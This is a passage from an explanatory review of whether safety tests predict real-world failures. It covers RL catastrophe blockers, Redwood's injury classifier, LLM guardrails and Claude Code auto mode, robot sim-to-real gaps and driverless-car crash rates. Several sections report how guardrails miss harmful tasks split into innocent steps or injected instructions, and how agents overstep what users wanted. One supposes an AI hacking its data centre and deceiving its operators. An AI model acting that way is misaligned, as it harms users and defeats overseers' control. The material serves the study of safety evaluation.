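At the cliff edge, this method led to 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training than ordinary reinforcement learning. The ordinary agent fell more than 900 times before it learned not to, while all the falls in the new method's training were the contractors' mistakes. Leaving out every recording with a fall made no significant difference to the finished agent's safety. However, the ordinary agent collected all three apples, while the safer one averaged two. In the version with the blocks, the ordinary agent pushed them apart to keep its reward high and barely attempted the task.

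These catastrophes are still simple, and a program can count them. The method also relies on people recognising when a situation is unsafe or nearly unsafe. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the cup would go from safe to broken with almost no stage in between. They think this assumption is reasonable for present tasks, but perhaps too strong for future systems that might tamper with their rewards in ways people can't detect.

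A learned simulator could in principle also predict how safe an agent will be before anyone deploys it, but only if the simulator stays coherent for a whole episode and closely matches the arena. Rahtz and colleagues report that theirs did neither, so it wasn't good enough to forecast the agent's accidents, although it did help train a safer agent.

### Injuries in stories

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) had a language model read three sentences of a story and write the next one. They defined a catastrophe as a new sentence that introduced a physical injury to any character, which no simple program can detect. A classifier screened each new sentence, and the model wrote another if the classifier rejected it.

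The researchers trained the first classifier on about 166,000 excerpts from fan fiction, which contractors had labelled. In three further rounds, they added passages describing injuries that the classifier had wrongly accepted. Contractors wrote some of these, another language model paraphrased them, and contractors then produced more using a software tool. Training a system on its failures is called adversarial training.

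As in the Atari experiments, the researchers chose a very cautious threshold. The classifier rejected any sentence it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious. It therefore rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but human judges found the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones.

The researchers tested four classifiers, one from before the adversarial training and one from after each round, on 100,033 new excerpts, of which 2,447 contained an injury. Three classifiers, including the first, missed two injuries each, and the other missed three, so the extra training produced no measurable improvement on ordinary text. It did make failures harder to find for contractors searching with the tool, who took 26 minutes on average to find one in the final classifier, compared with 13 minutes in the first.

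Even at the low rate of two misses in 100,000, a system that writes 100 million sentences would let through about 2,000 injuries. This falls well short of the aim of avoiding even one catastrophe in deployment.

Redwood Research, which ran the study, published a harsher assessment in September 2022. *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* described the tone of the original announcement as "too positive". One researcher had since spent about 40 minutes constructing an example that explicitly described a character's gruesome death, and the final classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious. The team also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' examples, which would make failures in that style harder to find without making the classifier more reliable overall.

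Redwood Research also questioned whether the test resembled the catastrophes it cared about. A small classifier can miss an injury because it doesn't understand the sentence, and a larger model might fix that. The team worried most about catastrophes that require skill, such as an AI system hacking the data centre it runs on and feeding its operators false information. A model that could do this would presumably understand what it was doing. The two failures have different causes, so the rate of one is poor evidence about the rate of the other. The team suggested counting only vividly described injuries and testing the model that writes the stories, so that a failure would require some competence.

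### Newer blockers and unfamiliar harms

Many recent blockers are language models that classify text or the actions of other language models. Developers often call them guardrails. They have far more general knowledge than the Atari blocker, but they can still fail when a familiar harm appears in an unfamiliar format.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) report in *UniGuard* that a small guardrail model called Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of 85 on one set of chat prompts but only 10 on records of agents using tools. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a classifier finds most of the unsafe cases and raises few false alarms. The researchers then trained the same model on 1,000 safety cases, each written in several formats, including a conversation and a record of an agent's actions. Its score on the agent records rose to 66, and it did about as well as before on chat, so much of the failure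 was due to format. The researchers do not claim that the improvement extends to entirely new areas of harm.

Larger models do not necessarily solve the problem. *AgentHazard* (2026) tested guardrails on harmful tasks divided into steps that look innocent on their own. No guardrail flagged more than 5% of the tasks when given only the first step, and the best flagged 27% when given all the steps. Three versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 15 and 17%, even though the largest has over ten times as many parameters as the smallest. This suggests that the training data mattered more than size.

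In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how a guardrail handles unfamiliar risks. They trained theirs on SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which danger builds up over many steps, and then ran it with the same thresholds on three benchmarks that mostly involve immediate hazards. The table compares it with TRACES, an earlier guardrail. "Caught" is the percentage of unsafe runs in which the guardrail intervened, and "false alarms" is the percentage of safe runs in which it did.

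| Benchmark | Main risks | DreamGuard: caught | DreamGuard: false alarms | TRACES: caught | TRACES: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift (used for training) | Danger that accumulates | 96.3 | 3.7 | 96.3 | 33.3 |
| AgentDojo | Malicious instructions in material the agent reads | 76.9 | 29.4 | 35.0 | 20.0 |
| Agent Security Bench | Direct and indirect attacks | 74.2 | 13.6 | 16.2 | 21.8 |
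| ASSE-Security | Data leaks, misuse of credentials | 77.2 | 9.8 | 72.8 | 36.1 |

On SafetyDrift, the two guardrails caught the same share of unsafe runs, but on Agent Security Bench one caught more than four times as many as the other. DreamGuard's false alarm rate also rose from 3.7% on SafetyDrift to as much as 29.4% elsewhere. Lin and colleagues had set its thresholds using safe runs from SafetyDrift, which evidently differ from safe runs elsewhere.

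The ranking of guardrails also changed. Lin and colleagues compared seven guardrails, and the rank correlation between the guardrails' F1 scores on SafetyDrift and on the other benchmarks is 0 for AgentDojo, 0.07 for Agent Security Bench and 0.25 for ASSE-Security. Seven systems are too few for a precise estimate, but someone choosing a guardrail by its SafetyDrift score would have learned almost nothing about how those below first place ranked elsewhere. The top scorer on SafetyDrift, DreamGuard, would still have been a good choice, since it came first on two of the other benchmarks and third on AgentDojo.

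Some results are more encouraging. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) trained a classifier without certain risk topics and then tested it on them. In three cases out of four, it did about as well as a version trained on every topic. But this classifier judges only users' requests, and harmful requests on many topics often share clues, such as hostile wording, that an agent's command to delete a file may lack. Even for text, performance varies widely by type of harm. In a set of cases based on Instagram's rules, *Poly-Guard* (2025) found that guardrails had an average F1 of 71.5 for hate speech and 27.3 for people misrepresenting their identity.

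### A blocker in everyday use

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a blocker called auto mode. Before a potentially risky action runs, a language model checks it against written rules and the user's instructions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) report auto mode's error rates on several sets of dangerous actions.

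| Test set | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data (March) | 5.7% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted (March) | 17% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands planted in a study (August) | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, after improvements to the blocker (August) | 7% |

In March, the blocker missed nine of 52 real harmful actions (17%), three times its miss rate on artificial ones. The comparison is imperfect because the real set is small and the two sets contain different kinds of harm. It is still a reason not to treat the error rate on an artificial test as the rate in use. The blocker raised false alarms on only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees.

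In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the blocker correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, someone who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Entering the zone in Pong is always a catastrophe, but here the same command may be harmful or helpful depending on what the user meant, so a list of forbidden commands isn't enough to identify catastrophes.

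The August study also casts doubt on whether blockers should imitate human overseers. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one routine permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had no real project to protect, so they may have been less careful than usual. But actual users approve 97% of permission requests, so a blocker trained to imitate them would learn to approve almost everything.

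Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Another model judged how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Such harm was therefore 2.6 times as common with manual approval, a smaller difference than in the experiment, where testers let through about eight times as many dangerous commands as auto mode did. Users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, so even this smaller difference may not be entirely due to the blocker.

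## Whether simulated robot performance predicts real performance

Robotics researchers can run the same policy on the same task in a simulator and on a real robot, so they can compare tests with reality more cleanly than Anthropic could with auto mode. They call the difference between the two results the sim-to-real gap.

### Agents that took shortcuts through walls

Kadian and colleagues set up three arrangements of cardboard boxes in a room, scanned each with a 3D camera, and loaded the scans into the navigation simulator Habitat. Nine trained agents then drove between marked points in 405 simulated runs and 405 runs on a small wheeled robot.

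The simulator used the settings of a 2019 navigation competition, changed only to match the robot's body, camera and movements. Eight of the nine agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, but real success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18, so the simulator was nearly useless for predicting which agents would do well on the robot.

One cause was how Habitat handled collisions. A simulated agent that hit a wall slid along it, as characters do in many video games, while the real robot stopped on contact. The agents learned to exploit the sliding. Habitat measured each move as a straight line from start to finish, so sliding around a corner counted as a shortcut through the wall.

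Kadian and colleagues then searched for the settings that gave the highest correlation. They tried 22 combinations, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination was the competition settings with sliding turned off.

| | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for a score that also rewards short paths | 0.603 | 0.875 |
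| Pairs of agents in the wrong order by that score, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

The researchers chose this setting using the same nine agents and the same room, so the correlation might be lower for new agents or rooms. But real robots don't slide through walls, so the improvement is unlikely to be due only to chance in the search.

The problem persists in agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings, where sliding is still the standard setting. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) found that between 38.5 and 56.8% of these agents' successful runs included a collision, and the share was highest for the agent with the highest success rate. Turning sliding off raised the share of runs in which an agent got stuck from about 5% to between 43 and 71%. Of the surveyed papers that report standard results on this benchmark, only three state which setting they used.

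### High and low correlations since 2025

Most of the recent work involves robot arms, often controlled by vision-language-action models. These are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

Several studies report close agreement between simulation and reality. *WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt real scenes from 360-degree photographs and found a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real success rates. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt scenes from ordinary video and found an average correlation of 0.911 over seven tasks, with a mean maximum rank violation of only 0.018.

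*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Google DeepMind, 2025) uses a video generator instead of a physics program. The generator predicts what the robot's cameras will see after each movement. It ranked eight versions of a robot policy accurately. For the strongest version, it also predicted which changes to a scene would hurt performance most, with a correlation of 0.86. However, the success rates it predicted were lower than the real ones.

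Other studies found much weaker agreement. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five policies in three existing simulators and on a real arm. The average rank correlation with real performance ranged from 0.40 to 0.70 across simulators. *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* (2026) compared nine models on the simulated and real halves of the RoboDojo benchmark. The rank correlation was 0.58 for success rates but only 0.18 for how far the robots got with each task, which another model estimated from video.

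| Study | Simulated scenes | What it compared | Correlation with reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Rebuilt from photographs | 4 policies at 4 levels of unfamiliarity | r = 0.91 |
| Ranawaka and colleagues | Rebuilt from video | 3 or 5 policies on each of 7 tasks | average r = 0.911 |
| *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* | Generated from real or edited images | 1 policy under 4 kinds of scene change | r = 0.86 |
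| *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* | Three existing simulators, with matched tasks | 5 policies under up to 4 kinds of change | average ρ = 0.40, 0.575 and 0.70 |
| *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* | An existing benchmark, with only some tasks shared | 9 policies | ρ = 0.18 to 0.58 |

### Why the results differ so much

The most obvious difference is that the studies with high correlations rebuilt or generated their scenes from images of the real setup. This seems to help, but it isn't enough. When Ranawaka and colleagues ran the same policies in their own system and in PolaRiS, which also rebuilds real scenes, the correlation for PolaRiS was more than 0.59 lower. PolaRiS predicts real performance better when researchers first give each policy a little training on its simulated images, which Ranawaka and colleagues did not do for either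 system.

*A Practical Recipe* found a similar benefit from brief training in simulation. In the best of its three simulators, this raised the average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. A policy trained on real images may do badly in a simulator only because the simulated images look unfamiliar, and brief training partly corrects this. Too much training may make simulated results less predictive, because the policy can memorise particular movements, which hides how poorly it copes with anything new.

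The same study also gives the best evidence that the choice of simulator matters, since the simulator changed while the policies, tasks and real robot stayed the same. On the real arm, unfamiliar objects reduced performance the most, followed by changes in layout. Only the simulator with the highest correlation reproduced this pattern. When the researchers replaced a banana in one task with five other objects, including a carrot and a hot dog, the success rates changed but the ranking of the policies stayed the same.

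The correlations also measure different things. Lu and colleagues plotted four policies at four levels of unfamiliarity, from scenes like those in training to new scenes with new objects. If all the policies do worse in unfamiliar conditions, a simulator that captures only that drop will produce a fairly high correlation, even if it distinguishes poorly between the policies. The 0.86 from the video generator comes from a single policy, so it measures how well the generator predicts which conditions are hard, not which policy is better.

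Ranawaka and colleagues compared only three policies on three of their seven tasks. Three unrelated points have about a 14% chance of producing a correlation above 0.9. An average of 0.911 over seven tasks is very unlikely to be luck, but the correlation for any one of those tasks is weak evidence. Five policies are also few, since a random order of five has about a 12% chance of reaching a rank correlation of 0.7.

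Correlations are also unstable when the policies are about equally good. Ranawaka and colleagues gave untrained policies the easier tasks and specially trained policies the harder ones, so that success rates wouldn't all be near zero. In the real half of RoboDojo, eight of the nine models succeeded less than 5% of the time. The percentages imply about 170 trials for most models, which would mean that only five successes separated second place from joint sixth. That order might change if someone repeated the real trials. Of the nine models, though, π0.5 came first by a clear margin in both simulation and reality, so a developer who only wanted the best one could have chosen it from the simulated results.

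Finally, some tasks are harder to simulate than others. Six RoboDojo tasks were run both in simulation and on real robots, and every model made less progress on them overall in reality. The gap was largest for hanging mugs, inserting tubes and sorting objects, which require precise alignment or complicated contact. It was smaller for stacking bowls, and robots did better in reality at putting pens in a holder. The video generator also has trouble with contact, and in one case an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

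Physics simulators have particular difficulty with soft materials, so Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, trained a video generator on recordings of a surgical robot. They report a strong correlation between simulated and real results for suturing tasks on a practice pad, but describe their experiments on pig gallbladders as preliminary.

### Combining many simulated trials with a few real ones

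A biased simulator can still help estimate a robot's real success rate. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) introduced SureSim, which uses a statistical method called prediction-powered inference to correct the results of many simulated trials with a small number of real ones.

The researchers run n real trials and simulate each of the same n scenes. They also simulate N further scenes of the same kind. Let Y be the real outcome in a scene, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let f be the simulated outcome. In its basic form, the estimate of the real success rate is

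(average of f over the N extra scenes) + (average of Y − f over the n paired scenes).

Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of 1,000 scenes run only in simulation. In another 50 scenes, run both in simulation and in reality, it succeeds in 72% of the simulated runs and 60% of the real ones. The simulator overstates the success rate by 12 points in those 50 scenes, so the estimated real success rate is 70 − 12 = 58%.

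The correction removes the simulator's average error in either direction. The benefit of the extra simulations is a more precise estimate than the 50 real trials could give alone, but only if the simulator tends to succeed and fail in the same scenes as the real robot. If r is the correlation between f and Y across scenes, N is very large, and the researchers give the simulated results the best possible weight, the variance of the estimate is

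Var(Y) × (1 − r²) / n.

Without a simulator, the variance of the estimate would be Var(Y)/n. The table shows how many real trials alone would match the precision of 50 real trials combined with unlimited simulation.

| Correlation between paired outcomes | Equivalent number of real trials |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 67 |
| 0.7 | 98 |
| 0.9 | 263 |

At a correlation of 0.3, unlimited simulation helps only as much as five extra real trials. If simulated and real outcomes have equal variance, the basic formula, which gives the simulated results full weight, is less precise than ignoring the simulator whenever the correlation is below 0.5.

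SureSim has a hedged version for this situation, which computes one confidence interval with the simulator and another from the real trials alone. It splits the 5% chance of error allowed for a 95% interval between them, with 3.75% for the first and 1.25% for the second, so their overlap is a valid 95% interval. By the usual normal approximation, this overlap is at most about 27% wider than an ordinary 95% interval from the real trials, however bad the simulator is.

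How much simulation improves the precision of SureSim's estimate depends on how well simulated and real results correlate across scenes for one policy, whereas most of the studies above report correlations across policies. A simulator could have one without the other. Suppose one policy succeeds 80% of the time and another 40%, both in simulation and in reality, but the scenes where each policy fails in simulation are unrelated to the scenes where it fails in reality. The simulator ranks the policies correctly and gets both success rates right, but it doesn't make SureSim's estimate more precise.

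Rare harms make the method harder to use. If a robot injures someone in one trial out of 1,000, there is about a 95% chance that 50 real trials will include no injuries. The researchers would have no real injuries to compare with the simulated ones, so they couldn't measure the correlation.

### Predicting harm instead of success

Nearly all of these studies predict whether a robot will complete its task. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI-written programs for robots and other machines, notes that researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes in simulation also works in reality. Researchers compare simulated and real safety violations even less often.

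*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 200 simulated household tasks with safety rules separate from the goal. For example, a robot might have to fetch an object from a crowded table without knocking anything over, or put the lid on a container before moving it. A program checks the rules at every step. Among policies trained for these tasks, 6 to 21% of successful runs broke a rule. Two policies had almost the same success rate, 32.0 and 31.8%, but one broke rules in 23.8% of its runs and the other in 17.5%.

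The researchers also ran policies on a physical arm in roughly matching scenes. The policies ranked in the same order as in simulation. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for task success, 0.88 for safe success (finishing the task without breaking a rule), and 0.09 for the rate of violations.

The 0.88 is weaker evidence about safety than it looks. Most successful runs in the simulator were also safe, so a policy's rate of safe success largely reflects its ability to do the task. The violation rate is the better test of whether simulation predicts harm, and the simulated violation rate barely predicted the real one.

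Part of the reason may be that a violation rate combines how often a robot touches the objects with how often it then breaks a rule. In simulation, before π0.5 was trained on these tasks, it touched the objects in 41% of runs and broke a rule in 54% of those, for an overall rate of 22%. After training, it touched the objects in 84% of runs and broke a rule in only 21% of those, but the overall rate fell only to about 18%. If a real robot touches the objects more or less often than its simulated copy, its violation rate will differ even if it is equally likely to break a rule once it touches them.

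Simulators can also miscount harm. Many detect contact using simplified shapes that can stick out beyond the visible object, so they can record a collision when the visible objects don't overlap. *VLPSA* (2026) tested a filter that keeps a robot arm from hitting things, and found that the visible shapes overlapped in 89% of recorded collisions without the filter but only 41% with it. A raw count therefore makes the filter look less effective than it is, because a larger share of the remaining collisions may be false.

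In real tests, by contrast, researchers try to prevent the harm they want to measure. Kadian and colleagues limited each run to 40 collisions to protect their robot. In *CostNav* (2025), a 50-kilogram delivery robot drove through eight situations on a real pavement. In two of them, an operator stopped it before a collision was complete, so the researchers had to estimate how hard it would have hit.

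Results for safeguards are more encouraging. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) tested a shield that overrides a robot's movements when its laser sensor detects a nearby obstacle. The robot's success rate fell from 77.1% in simulation to 61.1% in reality, mainly because of errors in tracking its position and executing movements. But it had no collisions in 18 real runs, compared with a collision rate of 27.8% with the shield off. The shield doesn't use the position tracker, so it kept working when the tracker failed. This is evidence that the method carries over to real robots, though with so few runs the true collision rate could still be as high as 15%.

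Simulation can also show which kinds of harm to expect. Google DeepMind researchers used their video generator to look for dangerous behaviour in edited scenes. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors lying on the keyboard. The researchers recreated these scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. They don't report how many simulated dangers did not occur in reality, or how many real ones the simulator missed.

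A video generator may miss harms that are absent from its training recordings. A preliminary experiment by Zbinden and colleagues indicated that recordings of failures are important for training a surgical simulator. Such recordings are probably scarce for serious harms, because operators try to stop the robot before it causes them.

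## Whether simulated driving failures predict failures on the road

Driverless cars provide much more data on real harm than laboratory robots do. They have driven hundreds of millions of miles on public roads, and US rules require their operators to report crashes. Collisions are also among the real failures most similar to catastrophes in toy environments, because they are easy to detect and people rarely disagree about whether they are bad.

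### A hesitating pedestrian, simulated and real

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested whether dangerous situations found in a simulator are also dangerous on a test track. They scanned part of GoMentum Station, a closed test site in California, and built a digital copy that included the bumps and cracks in the road. The simulated car and the real one, a Lincoln, both ran Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software.

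In every test, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates partway and then walks on. Three numbers define a test case: how long the pedestrian waits before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walk before hesitating (4 to 7 metres), and how long they hesitate (1 to 3 seconds).

The researchers wrote the safety rule in a formal logic, so that a program could check it throughout a run:

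G(distance > 2.5 m).

G means "at every moment", and the distance is between the centres of the car and the pedestrian. The program also recorded the margin, which is the smallest distance in the run minus 2.5 metres. A negative margin means the run was unsafe.

The rule is crude because it measures distance from the car's centre. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the centre and the side is 0.95 metres from it, so the same limit leaves about 40 centimetres in front of the car and 1.55 metres beside it. In some runs, the car therefore broke the rule without coming close to a collision.

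In simulation, 2% of 1,294 cases were unsafe. The researchers ran seven of the simulated cases on a track, two to five times each, using a motorised platform to pull a pedestrian dummy across the road.

| Result in simulation | Cases chosen | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but similar to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, and similar to other safe cases | 2 | 5 | 0 |

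When a case was unsafe in simulation, 5 of 8 track runs (62.5%) were also unsafe, and when it was safe in simulation, 14 of 15 (93.3%) were also safe. If simulation and track results were unrelated, agreement at least this strong would occur less than 1% of the time, treating the runs as independent.

The simulator was much worse at predicting how close the car would come to the dummy. In one case, the smallest distance was 5.85 metres in simulation but 1.94 metres in one of the track runs. In another, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres across five track runs. Some of this variation arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. But when Fremont and colleagues re-simulated four of the track runs with the timings recorded on the track, the simulated car still took a noticeably different path from the real one. They concluded that the simulator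 was not accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car.

The track runs also helped explain the failures. In the only collision, Apollo did not detect the dummy for at least a second. In another unsafe run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, it kept switching between giving way and going first.

### Why 62.5% is not a road risk

These percentages depend on which cases the researchers chose to test on the track. They chose two of the roughly 26 unsafe cases and five of the nearly 1,270 safe ones. They picked three of those five because a small error might make them unsafe.

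If the track results held for all 1,294 cases, about 16 of the 26 cases that the simulator flagged would be unsafe on the track, along with about 85 of the cases it passed. The simulator would then have missed five out of every six dangerous cases, even though 93.3% of the cases it passed would be safe. The real number of misses is probably lower, because the only unsafe run among the passed cases came from a case chosen for being close to failure. But five runs of the clearly safe cases are too few to confirm this.

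The 2% also isn't the risk of failure on the road. The researchers made every delay within their range equally likely, which isn't true of real pedestrians, and every case had a pedestrian stepping out in front of a turning car. Calculating a risk per mile would require knowing how often that happens on real roads and how often each kind of hesitation occurs.

Track tests could supply more data, but they are slow. About eight people spent half a day setting up this one and another half day on about 25 runs. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool that generates varied traffic scenes from short descriptions, but evaluates it only in simulation.

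### How many miles without a failure are enough

Testing on real roads avoids the problem of choosing cases, but serious crashes are rare. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

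The 3 in 3/n comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. After 1,000 clean trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. This is six times the forecast from Jeffreys smoothing for the same record, because smoothing gives a single estimate and 3/n is a cautious upper limit. With very few trials, the exact formula is better. For the five clean runs of the clearly safe cases at GoMentum, it gives a failure rate of up to 45%.

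Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to cars. People in the United States died in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive

3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

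A real fleet will have some failures, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far it must drive to measure its failure rate. An estimate within 20% of the true rate requires about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 failures, whatever the rate is. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would drive about 8.8 billion miles before 96 deaths occurred.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
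|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, if there are no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

As with the blocker in Pong, the evidence becomes harder to gather as performance improves. The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same, but operators update their software, and miles driven with an old version are only indirect evidence about a new one.

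A developer can easily drive 275 million miles in a simulator, but the resulting upper limit on the failure rate would apply only to the simulated world, as with extra games of Pong.

### Searching for failures

Random testing wastes most of its effort on easy situations. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, instead trained a neural network to predict which situations would defeat an agent. A good agent fails too rarely to provide many examples, so the network learned from earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often while they were still in training. The search then had three steps:

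1. Draw many starting situations at random.
2. Run the agent in the one with the highest predicted chance of failure.
3. Repeat until the agent fails.

The researchers tried this on a simulated racing car and on a simulated human body that had to stay upright. For the car, the catastrophe was hitting a wall and the starting situation was the shape of the track. The table gives the median number of runs needed to find one failure, across five agents.

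| Task | Random testing | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Staying upright | 110,000 | 33 |

Random testing of the typical standing agent would have needed more than 300,000 runs, more than the agent's whole training used, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. A developer who ran fewer tests could easily have concluded that the agent never fell.

The search does not show how often failures happen. It found a crash after about five runs because it chose dangerous tracks, while on ordinary tracks the car crashed about once in 1,000 runs. To estimate the frequency, Uesato and colleagues used a second method that also favours dangerous situations but gives each failure a weight:

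estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ w(xₜ) cₜ, with w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

Here cₜ is 1 if run t fails and 0 otherwise, p(x) is how often situation x occurs normally, and q(x) is how often the test uses it. If sharp bends make up 1% of normal tracks but 50% of the tests, each failure on a sharp bend has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If 100 tests produce five failures, all on sharp bends, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.02/100, or 1 in 1,000.

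This method could reliably estimate the driving agent's failure rate to within a factor of three after 750 runs, compared with 11,000 for random testing. In a comparison of 50 versions of the standing agent, random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The weighted method picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have picked on average.

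All this depends on knowing p(x), which Uesato and colleagues knew because a program generated the tracks. Nobody has a comparable description of public roads, so a failure found by search can show that a danger exists but not how often it occurs there. Developers looking for rare misbehaviour in language models face the same difficulty. The method can also miss failures if the finished agent fails in ways that its weaker predecessors did not.

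### Reconstructed crashes and the road record

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has published both simulated and real results. In a 2021 study, its researchers reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with the company's software. When the software replaced the driver who had started the crash, the simulated car avoided every one. When it replaced the other driver, the car avoided 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining 8%, another vehicle hit it from behind.

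Waymo (2023) cites these reconstructions, along with its early road results, as evidence that its cars reduce injuries and deaths. The reconstructions correctly predicted which kind of crash would be hardest to prevent. In Waymo's road data, front-to-rear collisions show the smallest significant reduction of any type of injury crash, with 73 where human drivers would have had about 139. They make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of the human ones. This was fairly easy to predict, though, since a driver can do little about being hit from behind.

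The reconstructions could not forecast Waymo's overall crash rate because they started from crashes that humans had caused. They could show a driverless car avoiding human mistakes but could not reveal new mistakes it might make.

The road record is now large. Waymo reports 220.6 million miles without a human driver up to March 2026, with these crash rates:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
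|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% lower |
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% lower |

The first row amounts to about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 50. Chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap that large. The choice of benchmark is a more serious concern. Waymo adjusts the human crash rates for the areas where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury-crash rate because about 32% of injury crashes are missing from police records. Without the second adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 73% instead of 82%.

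Deaths alone remain too rare for a firm conclusion. Waymo's total had reached 271 million miles by September 2026, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026). Kalra and Paddock calculated that even 275 million miles would be enough only if no one died in them.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a separate study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. Reviewers read the company reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%, so what counts as a crash is partly a matter of interpretation in mild cases. By this standard, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often, but were rear-ended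 only 40% less often.

Both analyses find that Waymo's cars crash less, but they differ on where the advantage is greatest. The Institute's city figures below come from ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), except the Austin figure, which comes from a Chinese news report, 快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026).

| City | Injury crashes, by Waymo's analysis | Crashes worth reporting to police, by the Institute's analysis |
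|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 90% lower | 35% lower |
| Austin | 79% lower | Slightly higher, on few miles |
| Phoenix | 72% lower | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 62% lower | 71% lower |

San Francisco ranks first in one column and third in the other. The columns differ in their periods, benchmarks and definitions of a crash, so the table can't show which difference matters most. But a simulator that predicted one column well would have predicted the other badly, so it is important to say in advance which outcome a test is meant to predict.

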